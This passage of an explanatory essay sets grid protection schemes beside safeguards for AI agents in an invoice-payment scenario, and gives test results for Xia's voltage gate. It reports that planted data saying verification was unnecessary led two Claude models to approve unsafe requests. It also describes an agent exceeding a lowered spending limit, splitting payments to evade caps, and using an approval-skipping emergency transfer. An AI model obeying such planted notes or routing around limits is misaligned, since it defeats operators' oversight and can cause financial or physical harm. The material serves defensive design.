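1. The gate reads four customer meters where the request should raise the voltage most. These readings come through a separate channel. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and refuses the request if any total is over the limit.
2. It carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the change in voltage with the prediction.

The table compares this gate with simpler remedies. The last column is for tests without an attack.

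| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 3% |
| Original, after asking the solar systems again | 94% | 3% |
| Original, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Original, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Separate meters and a partial trial | 3% | 22% |

The new gate's refusal rate looks high because every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. The meter check almost never refused safe requests farther from the limit.

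The gate's performance also depended on how it used the readings. When Xia fed the same four readings into the overall estimate of the grid's state, the false data outweighed them, and the estimate corrected only about a sixth of the error. The gate then approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% when it checked each meter directly, with both methods set to refuse similar shares of safe requests.

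The 3% figure is for an attacker who had not adapted to the new gate. Attacks designed for it initially got 87% of unsafe requests through, because the gate still took one input from the solar systems' reports. After Xia replaced that input with the operator's own settings, the share getting through fell to 20%. The gate also approved 12% of unsafe requests when the records listed a solar system on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, compared with 42% for the original gate. The separate meters helped less in this case because their phase labels came from the same records.

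Xia also had three Claude models handle requests. Without the gate, they usually checked the separate meters on their own, and none of the 174 unsafe requests under attack led to a violation. But when the data included a note that verification was unnecessary, two of the models approved three unsafe requests between them. Applying the gate to their decisions prevented all three violations.

In another experiment, two of the models had the gate as an optional tool. They used it in 93% to 100% of runs, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. A simple script that never used the tool caused 72 violations. Making the gate compulsory prevented all of them but also blocked the script's safe requests. A compulsory gate therefore adds little while an agent is careful, and its value depends on how likely the agent is to stop checking. The experiments used one simulated grid and one family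 of models, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

The invoice company has the same weakness as Xia's original gate, because its third agent checks each payment against the first agent's record. A better check would compare the original invoice with a purchase order from another system. For a new bank account, the company could run a test similar to Xia's partial trial by sending one dollar and calling the supplier at a phone number already on file to confirm that it arrived.

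### Margins and limits

A grid with spare capacity can absorb a wrong trip whatever caused it. Besides the reserves and faster control described earlier, operators can reduce the load on the few lines whose loss would do the most damage. In simulations of a 200-bus network, moving power equal to about 1% of total demand from critical lines to others reduced the expected size of a blackout by up to 80%. Restricting only the five most critical lines worked almost as well as restricting them all.

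The largest benefit came when demand was low. The cheapest way to meet low demand was to run a few large power stations, which heavily loaded the lines leaving them. At the highest demand tested, moving about 1.4% of demand only halved the risk. Relieving about 5% of the lines would have made matters worse, because the power would have moved to other lines that were nearly full. The method also costs money, since the cheapest generators may have to produce less.

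The equivalent for agents is to limit how much any one of them can do before someone notices a problem. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on requests, resources and the number of helpers an agent can start, along with narrower permissions each time one agent delegates to another. For the invoice company, such limits could look like this:

| Limit | Example | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The second agent can pay only approved accounts | A forged or misread account number |
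| Spending | A maximum total for each day | The loss from any one defect |
| Rate | Two payments a second | A rush that overloads the monitor |
| Shared services | A separate login and request quota for each agent | Retries by one agent that block the others |

The rate limit would prevent the quarter-end failure even if nobody knew about the two-second timeout. The monitor needs 0.4 seconds for each payment, so no queue forms at two payments a second. Paying 600 invoices would take five minutes instead of two and a half. If the company had to stop the agent and this took 35 seconds, 70 payments would go out during that time instead of 140.

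A limit works only if the software checks it at the right time. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the figure to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel.

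Margins also protect better against accidents than against an attacker who knows where they are. In Xia's tests, the attacker aimed below the stricter limit, so a margin wide enough to help also refused every safe request. An agent looking for ways around a cap on each payment could split one large payment into several small ones, though a cap on the daily total would still limit the loss.

### Failing open or failing closed

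The company also has to decide what happens when the monitor does not respond. At present, the two-second rule makes the software fail open. If the software failed closed, it would hold each payment until the monitor had checked it.

On the last day of the quarter, failing closed would delay payments by no more than about 90 seconds, which is the wait for payment number 600 under the earlier formula (0.15 × 600 + 0.25 seconds). The two-second rule lets 589 payments go out unchecked to avoid that delay.

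The harm would be much greater if the monitor broke down for three days. No supplier would be paid, and some might stop deliveries. The company could instead let payments under $2,000 go to known suppliers during a breakdown, up to a total of $50,000, and hold the rest. That total would cap its losses from unchecked payments.

Relay engineers face the same choice when a communication channel fails. In a blocking scheme, a failed channel allows a relay to trip a healthy line. Barnes and colleagues also describe permissive schemes, in which a relay needs a signal from the other end of the line before it trips, so a failed channel tends to prevent or delay a trip. Which scheme is safer depends on whether a missed fault or a needless trip would do more harm at that point on the grid.

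Someone needs to know when a safeguard fails, whichever way it fails. Operators got no warning when the remote terminal lost both power supplies in 2003. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, the system should have shown zero or full-scale values for every measurement when communication stopped, which operators would have recognized as false. The invoice company could raise an alarm at the first timeout, even if it decides to let the payment through.

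Failing closed can also put the agent under the same kind of pressure that failing tools did in the experiments. If the monitor holds every payment, the second agent may try the emergency transfer, which skips approval. The company would have to apply the same check to that transfer or remove the agent's access to it.
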